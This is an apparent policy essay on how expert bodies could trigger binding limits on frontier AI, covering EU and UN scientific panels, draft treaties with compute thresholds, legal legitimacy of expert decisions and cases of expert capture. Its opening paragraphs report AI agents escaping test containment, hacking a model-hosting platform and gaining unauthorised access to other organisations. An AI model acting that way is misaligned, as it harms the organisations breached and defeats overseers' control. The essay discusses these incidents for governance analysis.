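In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that can act on a computer by itself, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

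The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss such incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel then contributed questions to the requests. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

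The European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic in early December and could open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. In extreme cases, the Commission can go further and "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model, a spokesman said in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

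There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The Commission's account of the panel's work up to late November does not mention one, but the publication rules do not expressly cover alerts, so the panel could have issued one confidentially. The Commission did not need an alert, because it can use the same powers on its own initiative. Alerts matter most when the regulator is reluctant to act. Here the regulator was already asking questions, so the episode gives little indication of how the AI Office would respond to an unwelcome warning.

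The case exposed a possible gap in the AI Act, which exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the panel could warn about a dangerous model in a laboratory, but the Commission could do little until the company decided to sell it.

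### The United Nations panel can only warn

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Under the founding resolution, their reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the panel is at the first step of the scale. It has no power to demand documents or a reply.

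One difficulty in creating the panel was deciding how much influence governments should have over it. Under the compromise, the Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country. Governments therefore make the final decision on membership, but they do not approve the panel's reports line by line, as they do with the summaries of the UN's climate panel.

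The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The United States could not block the vote, but its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, even though the panel can't bind anyone.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also said that governments need scientific evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. That is a strong argument for agreeing on triggers in advance, but the panel's mandate does not allow it to prescribe them. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

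The panel can work much faster than this yearly schedule. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and the panel published an assessment of it on 21 September. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York.

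Nobody had to negotiate the text, which helps explain the speed. Governments can also leave the panel alone because its findings place no legal obligations on them. If a finding could stop a training run, they would probably want more control over the wording and the choice of experts.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and is also a member of the EU panel, but his warnings have different effects depending on the panel. No government has to respond when he warns about a model at the UN. If he persuades 30 colleagues on the EU panel to support the same warning, the AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do.

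### What governments have proposed

The proposal closest to a trigger comes from Finland and Norway. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies for mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation. It asks governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also invites UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

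A finding would therefore oblige states to meet. This would have some value, because governments and officials can avoid a decision by keeping it off the agenda, as WHO's leaders did with Ebola in 2014. But states that must agree can deadlock, as members of the Antarctic fisheries commission did over toothfish and krill. The call does not specify who would determine that a threshold had been crossed or what would happen if the states could not agree.

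Leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, supported the call when it appeared on 21 September, as did the Commission's president. The United States and China were not among the supporters, so the institution would at first convene states that mostly do not build the strongest models.

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge EU leaders to support the proposal. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, through which governments and central banks coordinate financial rules. That board's recommendations are not legally binding, but its members commit to following them and review one another's progress. A similar board for AI could be created without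 a treaty, but it would have to rely on peer pressure to restrain a state that thought it was ahead of its rivals in AI development.

The American government opposes international regulation of AI, arguing that it would hold back innovation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax", while the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an agreement. The White House has instead signed a voluntary accord with AI companies. Companies can accept such commitments faster than states can ratify a treaty, but they can also withdraw, and the commitments do not bind their Chinese competitors.

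European officials hope that the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November 2026 will improve the chances of a global pact. Uuk reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, sees an opening for talks with Congress but expects them to take time. Congress could pass domestic limits like Europe's, although the president could veto them. It could not bring the United States into a treaty by itself, because a president must submit the treaty and two-thirds of the Senate must approve it.

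China has been more willing to work through international bodies. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the accompanying action plan stressed the UN's role and developing countries' access to AI. Supporting an organisation that spreads AI is much easier for China than letting foreign experts halt a Chinese training run, so this record does not show how it would respond to a binding trigger.

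### The thirty-day power

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would give experts far more power than any government has proposed. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require supervision of those above 10²². In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the thirty-day power of the technical body's head to change these limits is one of several:

| Decision | Who makes it | How it can be stopped |
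| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the limits urgently | The technical head | Lapses after 30 days unless every council member approves |
| Allow a run between the two limits | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Either can refuse |
| Pause a supervised run that shows worrying capabilities | The technical body, until it considers the run safe | Veto by any council member |
| Exempt a safe use from the limits | The technical body | Veto by any council member |

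The power to pause a run comes closest to a capability trigger in the draft. It is at step four of the scale because the experts' order takes effect unless a government rejects it, though a single government's rejection is enough to block the order.

The emergency power is meant for sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most language models, reduced the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. If a similar discovery followed the treaty, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would reach a capability that had previously taken 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The technical head would have to lower the limit to about 1.4 × 10²³ to restore the original level of safety.

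A council would need to act quickly because the limit is small by industry standards. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at half their rated speed, could complete 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days, so a council that took a week to meet would be too late to stop such a run.

After thirty days, the United States or China could restore the old limit by withholding its approval. The country whose researchers had made the discovery would have the most to gain from doing so. The draft also gives each council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions. It is unclear whether a member could use this veto during the thirty days to end the emergency limit early, possibly within a day.

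The other country would still have some protection after the emergency limit lapsed. Every run between the two limits needs written approval from both countries' inspectors, so an American inspector could still refuse a Chinese run, and vice versa. The thirty-day rule is therefore less dangerous than it first appears. Deadlock over the limit leaves more training legal, but any particular run is still blocked if the inspectors disagree about it. The final safeguard is thus a rival government's refusal, which its inspectors can give without a scientific finding.

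The draft also has rules meant to reduce how often the limits must change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the technical body would have to cut the limit to a ninth within two years to keep the permitted models equally capable. The draft therefore bans research that would make training more efficient, and supervised runs may use only techniques on an approved list. If the ban worked, the limit would need fewer revisions, but experts would have to decide which research is dangerous, a much vaguer question than how many operations a run used.

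### The case for and against so much power

The main argument for this design is that nobody can predict which training run will produce a catastrophic system, so the limits must be low and experts must be able to lower them without delay. Models trained before the paper appeared, such as DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would already have exceeded the ban's limit. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China the vetoes because no agreement could work without those two countries, and they keep the council small so it can act quickly. They allow for adding other powerful states later.

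One objection is that controls on chips, researchers and training would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, a handful of people could end up controlling superhuman AI, which would concentrate power even more. This reply depends on their view that such systems are coming and that nothing milder would stop them, so someone who shares their worry but thinks a less intrusive treaty could work has no reason to accept it.

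The two vetoes raise a more practical problem. Every other party would accept limits that it had no vote on, and inspectors from two foreign powers could refuse its training runs. In return, it would be protected from a danger that those two powers had mostly created. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' influence to bring nearly everyone in, with sanctions available for those who refuse. They may be right about that influence, but neither it nor the threat of sanctions gives other countries much reason to trust the technical body, whose head the two leading governments appoint and can jointly dismiss.

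The two leading governments may not want the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they propose building up to one in stages, starting with transparency.

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a less demanding treaty that would ban training above a global compute cap and leave the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. Agreeing on the cap first would put a limit in place sooner, but governments would soon need someone to advise them on revising it as methods improved.

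Scholefield and colleagues propose allowing training above their compute threshold if it passes audits of the model, the developer's security and its internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Several of these institutes already test models, so governments could start without building a new organisation. The main weakness is that the institutes would decide how much risk the world should tolerate as well as measure it, and each of them answers to a government that may have its own companies to protect. Their findings would also depend on capability tests, which are better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

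### Who decides when the restrictions end?

A halt needs a rule for ending it, and here experts could have either a decisive vote or none. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Researchers have a record, over years, of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making systems behave as intended.
- There is an established consensus that the methods for aligning superhuman AI work.
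- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A cautious, globally monitored project exists to develop the technology.

The proposal leaves the details open and allows world leaders to add conditions on matters such as unemployment or the concentration of power. The first two conditions require expert judgment, but the decision would remain political because the council acts by consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the halt in place even if nearly every scientist thought it was safe to end. A country that was behind when the treaty began might do this to prevent its rival from pulling ahead again.

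Finke also leaves the decision to governments, for fear that a powerful expert council would deter states from joining. Governments would agree on the conditions for ending the restrictions after the restrictions had begun. The strongest objection is that states would be signing up without knowing what would end the restrictions. One government could join expecting the limits to last two years and another expecting twenty, and they would discover the disagreement only when one of them wanted to resume training.

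Giving experts the final decision would avoid that deadlock, but only if they could tell when the conditions had been met. By Finke's two standards, a consensus on alignment corresponds fairly well to the real risk but is hard to verify, because somebody has to choose whose agreement counts. A solved mathematical problem is much easier to verify, but it would give governments very little evidence about whether they could control the system that solved it.

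## When is an obligation set by experts legitimate?

If a technical body orders a company to stop training its best model, the company's government will ask what gives the experts that right. A body is legitimate if others are justified in accepting its right to decide, even when its decisions go against them. Bodansky (2007), in *The Concept of Legitimacy in International Law*, complains that writers often confuse this with whether people actually accept the body. He also recommends looking at how much authority an institution has, over which issues and of what type. By that standard, experts need a weaker justification for making a developer report a model than for making it stop training one.

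Experts might claim the right to decide because governments agreed to the procedure, because experts judge better than governments, or because the process is fair.

### What states agree to when they join

A government can consent to each new duty separately, or consent once to a procedure that will create duties later. Bodansky (1999), in *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, calls these specific and general consent. A scientific trigger depends on general consent. Bodansky compares the two kinds to a state letting a court hear one particular dispute and a state accepting the court's jurisdiction over future disputes in advance.

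Churchill and Ulfstein (2000) note in *Autonomous Institutional Arrangements in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that some lawyers call a treaty meeting's power "legislative" only if a majority can bind a minority that cannot opt out. The ozone adjustments meet that test. International law lets states accept such a power, but they rarely do. Scott argues in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* that even the newer techniques in environmental treaties have not moved far from the principle of consent.

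General consent is weaker than it looks, partly because of who gives it. Bodansky points out that when changes take effect unless a state objects, ministers usually decide whether to object. A new duty can therefore bind a country without a vote in its legislature.

Silence may also mean that nobody had time to read the proposal, and the right to object is of little use to a ministry that lacks the staff to assess it. Fitzmaurice (2023), in *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty*, describes this problem in shipping treaties, where an amendment is stopped only if a third of the parties object. After one set of safety amendments in 1981, Brazil said it would have difficulty complying and submitted its own timetable. In 1986, Colombia said it could not afford to carry out an amendment on pollution from ships.

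The harder it is to leave a treaty, the less a state's continued membership shows that it still consents. Under the Montreal Protocol, a state must have been a party for four years before it can withdraw, and it faces trade restrictions once it does. The measures that make a treaty effective can therefore make membership weaker evidence of consent.

### How far can consent stretch?

Updated numbers are the easiest case. A state that joined the ozone treaty knew that the parties might tighten the timetables, because the treaty contained both the timetables and the procedure for changing them. But even when a number stays fixed, interpretation can expand the obligation. Under a European agreement on sulphur pollution, states had to cut emissions by at least 30% by 1993. The parties later adopted a "common understanding" that emissions also had to stay down afterwards. This was a sensible reading,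 since a cut that lasted one year would achieve little, but according to Fitzmaurice it seriously affected which states the parties found in breach.

Experts can legitimately extend an obligation to new categories only if states agreed at the start to the test for adding them. Governments that joined the 1961 drug convention could not foresee every opioid later invented, but they had agreed to control new drugs whose abuse and harm resembled those of drugs already listed. If an AI treaty's only test were training compute, experts would have no comparable basis for adding systems that are dangerous for another reason.

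Decisions under a treaty stretch states' original consent furthest when they create new kinds of duty. The parties to the tobacco convention can take "decisions necessary to promote its effective implementation". According to Fitzmaurice, the legal scholar Lukasz Gruszczynski argues that such a general clause does not let them impose binding duties. In 1994 the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste decided to ban exports of this waste from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to the rest of the world. Because it was doubtful that a decision could create this duty, they adopted the ban again as an amendment in 1995. They disagreed until 2011 about how to count the ratifications it needed, and it entered into force in December 2019.

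A treaty's purpose can change too. The 1946 whaling convention was meant to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. Bodansky notes that if the later ban on commercial whaling rested on a belief that killing whales is wrong, science would be irrelevant to it. Supporters had to defend the ban as conservation because that was the purpose states had agreed to. Japan, which disputed that defence, left the convention in 2019.

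An expert body's standards can gain legal force even if its procedure for writing them stays the same. In 1962 two United Nations agencies created the Codex Alimentarius Commission to write food standards, which countries were free to ignore. Under trade agreements concluded in 1994, national rules that matched those standards were presumed lawful, and stricter rules needed scientific support. Some critics questioned whether a body designed to give advice should have such influence. Voluntary standards for testing AI could gain legal force in the same way, long after governments stopped paying attention to who was writing them.

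Consent seems to cover what a careful government could have foreseen when it joined the agreement. For AI, the size of a change matters as well as its kind. A government that lets experts move a compute threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ operations knows fairly well what it is accepting, but letting them set any threshold could allow them to close an industry. Drafters would do well to specify how large a change experts can make. The Institute of International Law's *Status and Functions of the Conferences or Meetings of Parties to Multilateral* (2025), a resolution on environmental agreements, concludes that lawyers can identify the legal effects of such meetings' decisions only case by case.

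### The methyl bromide case

In 2006 an American court had to decide what legal force this kind of consent has in domestic law. The dispute arose from a 1997 adjustment to the Montreal Protocol, in which the parties required developed countries to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005. Farmers inject this gas into soil to kill pests before planting. The adjustment allowed exemptions for "critical uses", in whatever amounts the parties later agreed were necessary.

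The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. Two expert groups assessed each country's requests, and the parties deadlocked in November 2003. At a special meeting in March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be newly produced and 1,283 had to come from existing stocks. They added that each country should take its available stocks into account. An earlier decision allowed new production only if stocks could not meet the need and users had done everything feasible to reduce that need.

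The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full 7,659 tonnes of new production, although the evidence suggested that American stockpiles were at least as large as the entire exemption. The EPA also let farmers without a critical use draw on those stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert expected the new production to cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

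The federal appeals court in Washington accepted that NRDC could sue, because two to four of its nearly half a million members would probably develop cancer as a result. But in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), it held that the parties' decisions "are not 'law'" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. The judges gave several reasons:

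- **The text:** the Protocol did not suggest that later decisions on exemptions would bind domestic courts. The parties had only made an "agreement to agree", and their decisions filled gaps in the treaty instead of interpreting unclear words.
- **The parties' conduct:** when they met again to set the 2006 exemptions, they neither started the treaty's compliance procedure against the United States nor told it to change course.
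- **The constitution:** if the decisions were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the president's signature and the Senate's approval.

The judges avoided deciding whether such an arrangement would be constitutional by reading the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiating. They compared the case to a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, the judges reasoned, nobody would think American law had changed.

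The Protocol banned all production except what the parties decided to permit, so the EPA could not allow any without the 2004 decision. The EPA could rely on that permission, but NRDC could not enforce the conditions attached to it. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a commentary on an international law blog, questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments. A state can owe a duty to other states even if its own courts will not enforce it.

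The court did not decide whether adjustments are enforceable, because both sides agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments. Congress had defined the Protocol in the Clean Air Act to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties", so someone trying to enforce an adjustment would have a statutory argument that NRDC lacked. The constitutional doubt would remain, since Congress would have approved limits not yet written. Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide. It told the EPA to follow a phase-out no stricter than the treaty's timetable as it stood on 21 October 1998, so that Congress itself would decide on any later tightening.

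An American government that joined an AI treaty would face the same choice. Congress could adopt future thresholds in advance, perhaps within a stated range, or wait and vote on each one. If Congress did neither, the executive could still carry out the experts' findings within its existing powers, but a company's rivals or critics probably could not force the executive to do so.

### What Germany's parliament must approve

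Germany's constitutional court has instead asked what parliament authorised when it approved a treaty. In 1999 NATO governments adopted a strategy that included crisis operations as well as the defence of members' territory. Opposition members of parliament argued that this changed NATO's treaty without parliament's consent. The court ruled that a treaty may develop without a new vote as long as governments do not amend it (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2001). But the German government may not go beyond parliament's original authorisation, and NATO must keep its purpose of preserving peace.

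The challenge failed, and the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2007) rejected a similar one over German forces in Afghanistan. The limit therefore leaves governments wide discretion. The court was stricter about the European Union in its *Judgment of 30 June 2009*, which generally requires parliament's approval before the government agrees to change EU treaty rules through procedures that don't require ratification.

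If judges applied the 2001 test to an AI treaty, they would probably uphold a lower compute threshold but not a decision to use the treaty's inspectors to enforce trade policy. The test suits a scientific trigger quite well because it allows updates without a new vote and still gives courts a standard for reviewing them.

### Do experts judge better?

Consent explains why a government should accept a procedure, but not why the procedure should give power to scientists. On that question, Bodansky cites Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates observes that the Athenians listened only to shipwrights about building ships, but to anyone about governing the city.

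The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the modern version of the argument, which holds that an authority is justified if people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. A country without a testing laboratory would probably do better to follow a good technical body than to guess whether a model can break into its power grid. The United States might not, because its own institutes and companies could know more than the body. The argument from competence is therefore weakest for the states that would have to obey the most burdensome orders, unless those states share their evidence with the body.

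A new AI body would also have no track record. Even the head of the UK AI Security Institute misjudged how long its hardest cyber test would last. The new body could earn trust by publishing forecasts for a few years before its findings had legal force, so that governments could see how often it was right.

Even an excellent record might not make a scientific body legitimate if all its experts came from a few countries. In 1994 the United States Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the UN's climate panel would have to represent a broad international consensus, possibly including most nations, to be seen as legitimate.

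### Reasons, a hearing and review

The losing side may accept a decision more readily if it has heard the reasons and had a chance to answer them. Under the ozone treaty's procedure for suspected breaches, which Fitzmaurice describes, for example, a committee of ten governments examines the case. The accused state may attend and argue, but it may not help write or adopt the recommendation about itself. All the treaty's parties then make the final decision together.

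An AI body would find this harder, because its evidence could be dangerous to share. A government whose company must stop training will want to see the test results, and other governments will want to know that the test was fair. If the body shows the results only to the government affected, the others have to trust the body that the test was fair. A hearing also takes time, although the body could act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as WHO did with the Ebola emergency of 2026.

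An expert body's decision is not legitimate if it falls outside the body's mandate, even if the procedure was good. The political scientist Steven Bernstein, whom Fitzmaurice quotes, warns that experts can violate legality by exceeding the powers that states agreed to give them. For example, a body set up to judge cyberattacks could not legitimately decide whether a model threatens jobs, however careful its hearing.

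The lawyer Jutta Brunnée nevertheless gives formal consent a secondary role. In work from 2002 that Fitzmaurice discusses, she argued that rules made by treaty meetings get much of their force from understandings that states develop by working together. States will accept a rule more readily if it is clear, consistent with other rules and applied as written. She expected them to insist on formal consent where shared understandings are thin, for example over new substances or controls, and thought that requiring consent could protect weaker states by letting them take part as equals. Her account helps explain why governments accept ozone adjustments after decades of practice. It also suggests that AI agreements are not ready for powerful automatic triggers, since governments still disagree about whether the danger is real.

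### Can governments choose the risk and scientists find the facts?

One way to limit what experts decide is to give them only questions of fact. In an example Bodansky quotes from the lawyer David Wirth, scientists can help set a limit on a chemical so that a lifetime's exposure gives a person no more than a one-in-a-million chance of cancer. Choosing one in a million instead of zero or one in a thousand is a public policy decision. A toxicologist has no special insight into how much money or convenience people should give up for safety, and voters cannot remove her if they disagree. This division also protects scientists, because governments have less reason to pressure someone who only reports a measurement.

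The problem is that the choice of measurement already determines which companies bear the burden. A threshold that counts only pretraining compute favors companies that improve their models by other means. If models are tested with their safeguards switched off, a company that spent heavily on safeguards gets no credit for them.

The burden of proof matters just as much. Suppose governments decide that a duty should apply to any model that can break into a certain network in at least 10% of attempts, and scientists give each model twelve attempts. Someone still has to decide how many successes are enough to trigger the duty.

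| Rule | Chance of catching a model that succeeds 10% of the time | Chance of catching a model that succeeds 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one success | 72% | 46% |
| At least three successes | 11% | 2% |

Under the first rule, nearly half of the models with only half the threshold capability face a duty governments never intended for them. Under the second, the public is exposed to most of the models governments wanted to control. Both rules implement the same political decision about acceptable risk, and a scientist could defend either as a technical standard.

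Defenders of the division can reply that governments should settle these choices beforehand too. The tuna commission did something similar when it chose the probabilities that its catch formula had to meet. For AI, governments could require a test to catch at least 90% of models that succeed in a tenth of their attempts. Scientists could then calculate that a test triggered by at least one success needs 22 attempts. They would also have to tell governments that this test catches 68% of models that succeed in only a twentieth of their attempts. Governments could accept those false triggers or fund a longer test that separates the two groups better.

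This reply works only for foreseeable choices. Nobody planned for the setup error in the UK institute's cyber test, and someone had to judge whether the results still counted. No annex could list every such accident, so experts will have to make some of these judgments themselves. The most governments can ask is that experts publish each judgment, explain who gains from it and let governments set a different rule for the next case.

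### States with and without developers

Few states host companies that build the strongest models. Other states would share the danger if a system escaped control or helped someone make a weapon, yet they have little influence over whether anyone builds it. On one view of democracy, decision-makers owe reasons to everyone they seriously affect, including foreigners. A council of only the United States and China would not meet that standard. The UN's scientific panel includes experts from other states, but its findings are not binding.

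Caution could also harm these states. If a technical body pauses a model or confines it to a few secure sites, countries that cannot build a substitute may wait longest to use it in medicine or farming. They can reasonably ask for both strict limits and guaranteed access to whatever the limits allow, although these demands will sometimes conflict.

Host states also have serious claims. Their companies would lose sales, foreign inspectors might learn their secrets, and a rival that cheated could overtake them. If every state had one vote, the large majority of states, which have no developers, could impose duties they would never have to carry out. Bodansky notes that conservative critics have long made a similar complaint about the UN General Assembly, where countries with a small share of the world's population can outvote the rest.

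But bearing the cost does not give a state the right to choose everyone else's risk. A country whose factories pollute a river can ask its neighbours downstream to help pay for cleaner ones, but it cannot reasonably claim that it alone should decide how much pollution in their water is acceptable. Host states' case for a say is strongest on how inspectors test models, how inspectors protect secrets, and how far experts may tighten a limit without a new agreement. The other states have an equally good case for a say in how much danger is acceptable, and for help if they lose access. The ozone treaty included a version of this bargain by paying developing countries' extra costs.

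The two leading governments may have reason to involve other states in setting limits, even though a treaty between the two would cover most of the dangerous training today. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train now would take about 4 × 10²² in five years. Many more countries could then train one, and the treaty would depend on governments that had no part in setting its limits.

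## How are technical bodies captured, and what protects them?

Even a body with a clear mandate and a fair procedure can come to serve the interests it is supposed to judge. Companies can supply its experts, governments can choose them, and either can control the evidence the experts see. States can also bypass the scientists and recruit votes among the governments that act on the scientific advice. When European ministers set fishing catch limits above the scientific advice, anyone could compare the two numbers. Capture is harder to detect when it reaches the experts, because their advice already suits the interested party.

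### When industry supplies the experts

The ozone treaty's technology panel needs people from industry because they know which substitutes work in factories and fields. According to *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010), industry supplied most members of the expert panels on CFCs. The phase-out was still quick. The largest producers expected to sell the replacements, so their experts had little reason to argue that switching was impossible.

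Producers and users of methyl bromide, the soil fumigant whose American exemptions ended up in court, had no such reward. Gareau argues that experts' ties to the industry led to disputes over whether the alternatives worked, which caused delay. These disputes mattered more under the exemption rules for methyl bromide, because its users could get an exemption if they had no technically and economically feasible alternative, whereas CFC users could get one only for something society needed. Growers and fumigators often knew the most about the alternatives and also had the most at stake. It is hard to say how much of the delay the experts caused, because the American government was also pressing for exemptions and in 2003 threatened to leave the treaty.

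UNEP's background paper *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) describes the experts who assessed the requests. Of the committee's 39 members, 11 had served for ten years or more and 27 came from developed countries. The treaty's fund did not normally pay for those 27 to attend, so their governments, organisations or companies did. Members who had helped to prepare a request, or had a financial or professional interest in the result, had to leave the discussion. Members declared their interests on forms, which the committee's own chairs kept. The governments making the requests supplied much of the evidence and could mark parts of it confidential.

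The parties ordered a review in March 2004, at the same meeting that granted the disputed American exemption. They wanted more transparency, a reasonable turnover of members, and some members with first-hand experience of replacing methyl bromide, who know the trade but do not depend on the gas. Under the new procedures in UNEP's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*, each request goes to a subgroup of appointed members on a revised timetable. In UNEP's *Decision XVIII/19*, the parties updated the disclosure rules for all the technology committees. In 2012 they adopted fuller conflict-of-interest guidelines and renewable terms of up to four years.

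Anyone can now read the declarations. According to UNEP's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members*, for example, one of the committee's chairs often works as a consultant for the agencies that implement the Protocol. The United States received its last critical-use exemption for 2016, but alternatives had improved in the meantime, so the decline in exemptions is weak evidence that the new rules worked.

### Secret advisers in the 2009 influenza pandemic

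In June 2009, WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared an influenza pandemic after consulting an emergency committee whose 16 members WHO would not name. The declaration activated governments' contracts to buy vaccine. The virus then killed far fewer people than WHO had feared, and antiviral drugs worth billions of dollars sat unused in government warehouses.

Cohen and Carter (2010), in *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, investigated the experts behind WHO's earlier pandemic planning. WHO's 2004 guidance told countries considering antiviral drugs that they would need to stockpile them in advance. The expert who wrote that part confirmed that Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. Two other contributors had also done paid work for manufacturers. None of the three seems to have hidden these ties. Two had declared them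 in medical journals, and the third said that participants had filled in WHO's forms. But WHO did not publish any of these ties with the guidance. A BMJ editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, said that WHO had adopted rules in 2003 for excluding experts from work in which they had a conflict of interest, and seemed not to have followed them.

Chan responded to the investigation by saying that commercial interests had "not for one second" entered her decisions, according to Fierce Pharma's *WHO hits back over H1N1 conflict of interest claims*. In *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe called on health authorities to publish every expert's declaration of interests and exclude people with conflicts from sensitive decisions.

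An outside committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the American Institute of Medicine, had unrestricted access to WHO's internal documents. Its report for WHO, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. WHO had delayed the declaration until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions, whereas vaccine makers would have wanted it sooner.

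Fineberg's committee was much more critical of how WHO had handled conflicts of interest. Five members of the emergency committee and one adviser had declared possible conflicts. WHO considered none serious enough to exclude anyone. It kept the names secret to protect members from outside pressure, but the secrecy made people suspect them. WHO published the names and ties only in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over.

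Cohen and Carter had doubted that the review would be independent. They reported that 13 of its 29 members came from the same roster of experts as the emergency committee, and that one was the emergency committee's chair. He resigned from the review before it finished. The review's conclusion is nonetheless more convincing than the accusation, because no critic produced direct evidence of commercial influence. But internal documents could not show whether years of paid work had shaped what the experts sincerely believed.

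Fineberg's committee recommended that WHO publish advisers' names and relevant ties when it proposes to appoint them, and let the public comment. It also called for clear standards for disqualifying people and a dedicated ethics officer. WHO now names the members of its emergency committees during an emergency, so the public can check for conflicts before the advice takes effect.

### Drug trials that reviewers could not check

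The same drugs show how an interested party can control the evidence. A study sponsored by Roche had reported that Tamiflu reduced hospital admissions by about 60%. In 2009, reviewers from the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that assesses medical research, could not verify this because they lacked the full trial data. Even honest reviewers with no ties to Roche depended on what it chose to release.

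Roche handed over the full trial reports in 2013. The following year, the Cochrane reviewers concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and they found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. But a later analysis of patient data, indirectly funded by Roche, found fewer admissions among patients with confirmed influenza. The two sides still disagreed, but both could now argue from the trial records.

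American regulators had seen patient-level data much earlier for a rival drug, zanamivir. Michael Elashoff, then a statistician at the Food and Drug Administration, told Cohen and Carter that he had tried to reproduce the manufacturer's analyses and found even less benefit than the company reported. The agency's advisers voted 13 to 4 against approval. The data had improved their advice, but the advice was not binding, and managers approved the drug anyway. By Elashoff's account, they wanted something on the market in case of a pandemic.

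### When governments choose the scientists

In February 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have Robert Watson replaced. Watson chaired the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, and had been outspoken about global warming. The next year the American government backed Rajendra Pachauri of India instead, and governments elected him by 76 votes to 49. The memo does not prove that ExxonMobil caused this, since many developing countries also wanted a chair from a developing country. The change of chair did not weaken the panel's findings, and in its next major report, in 2007, the panel called global warming unequivocal. Hundreds of scientists write these reports, so replacing one person gives a government little control over what the reports conclude.

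Governments have more control over the summary, which is the only part most politicians read. They approve it line by line and by consensus, while the scientists check that every change agrees with the underlying chapters. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some feared others would use them in climate negotiations. Line-by-line approval can therefore keep a finding from getting press coverage, although in this case the analysis remained in the full report, where anyone could read it.

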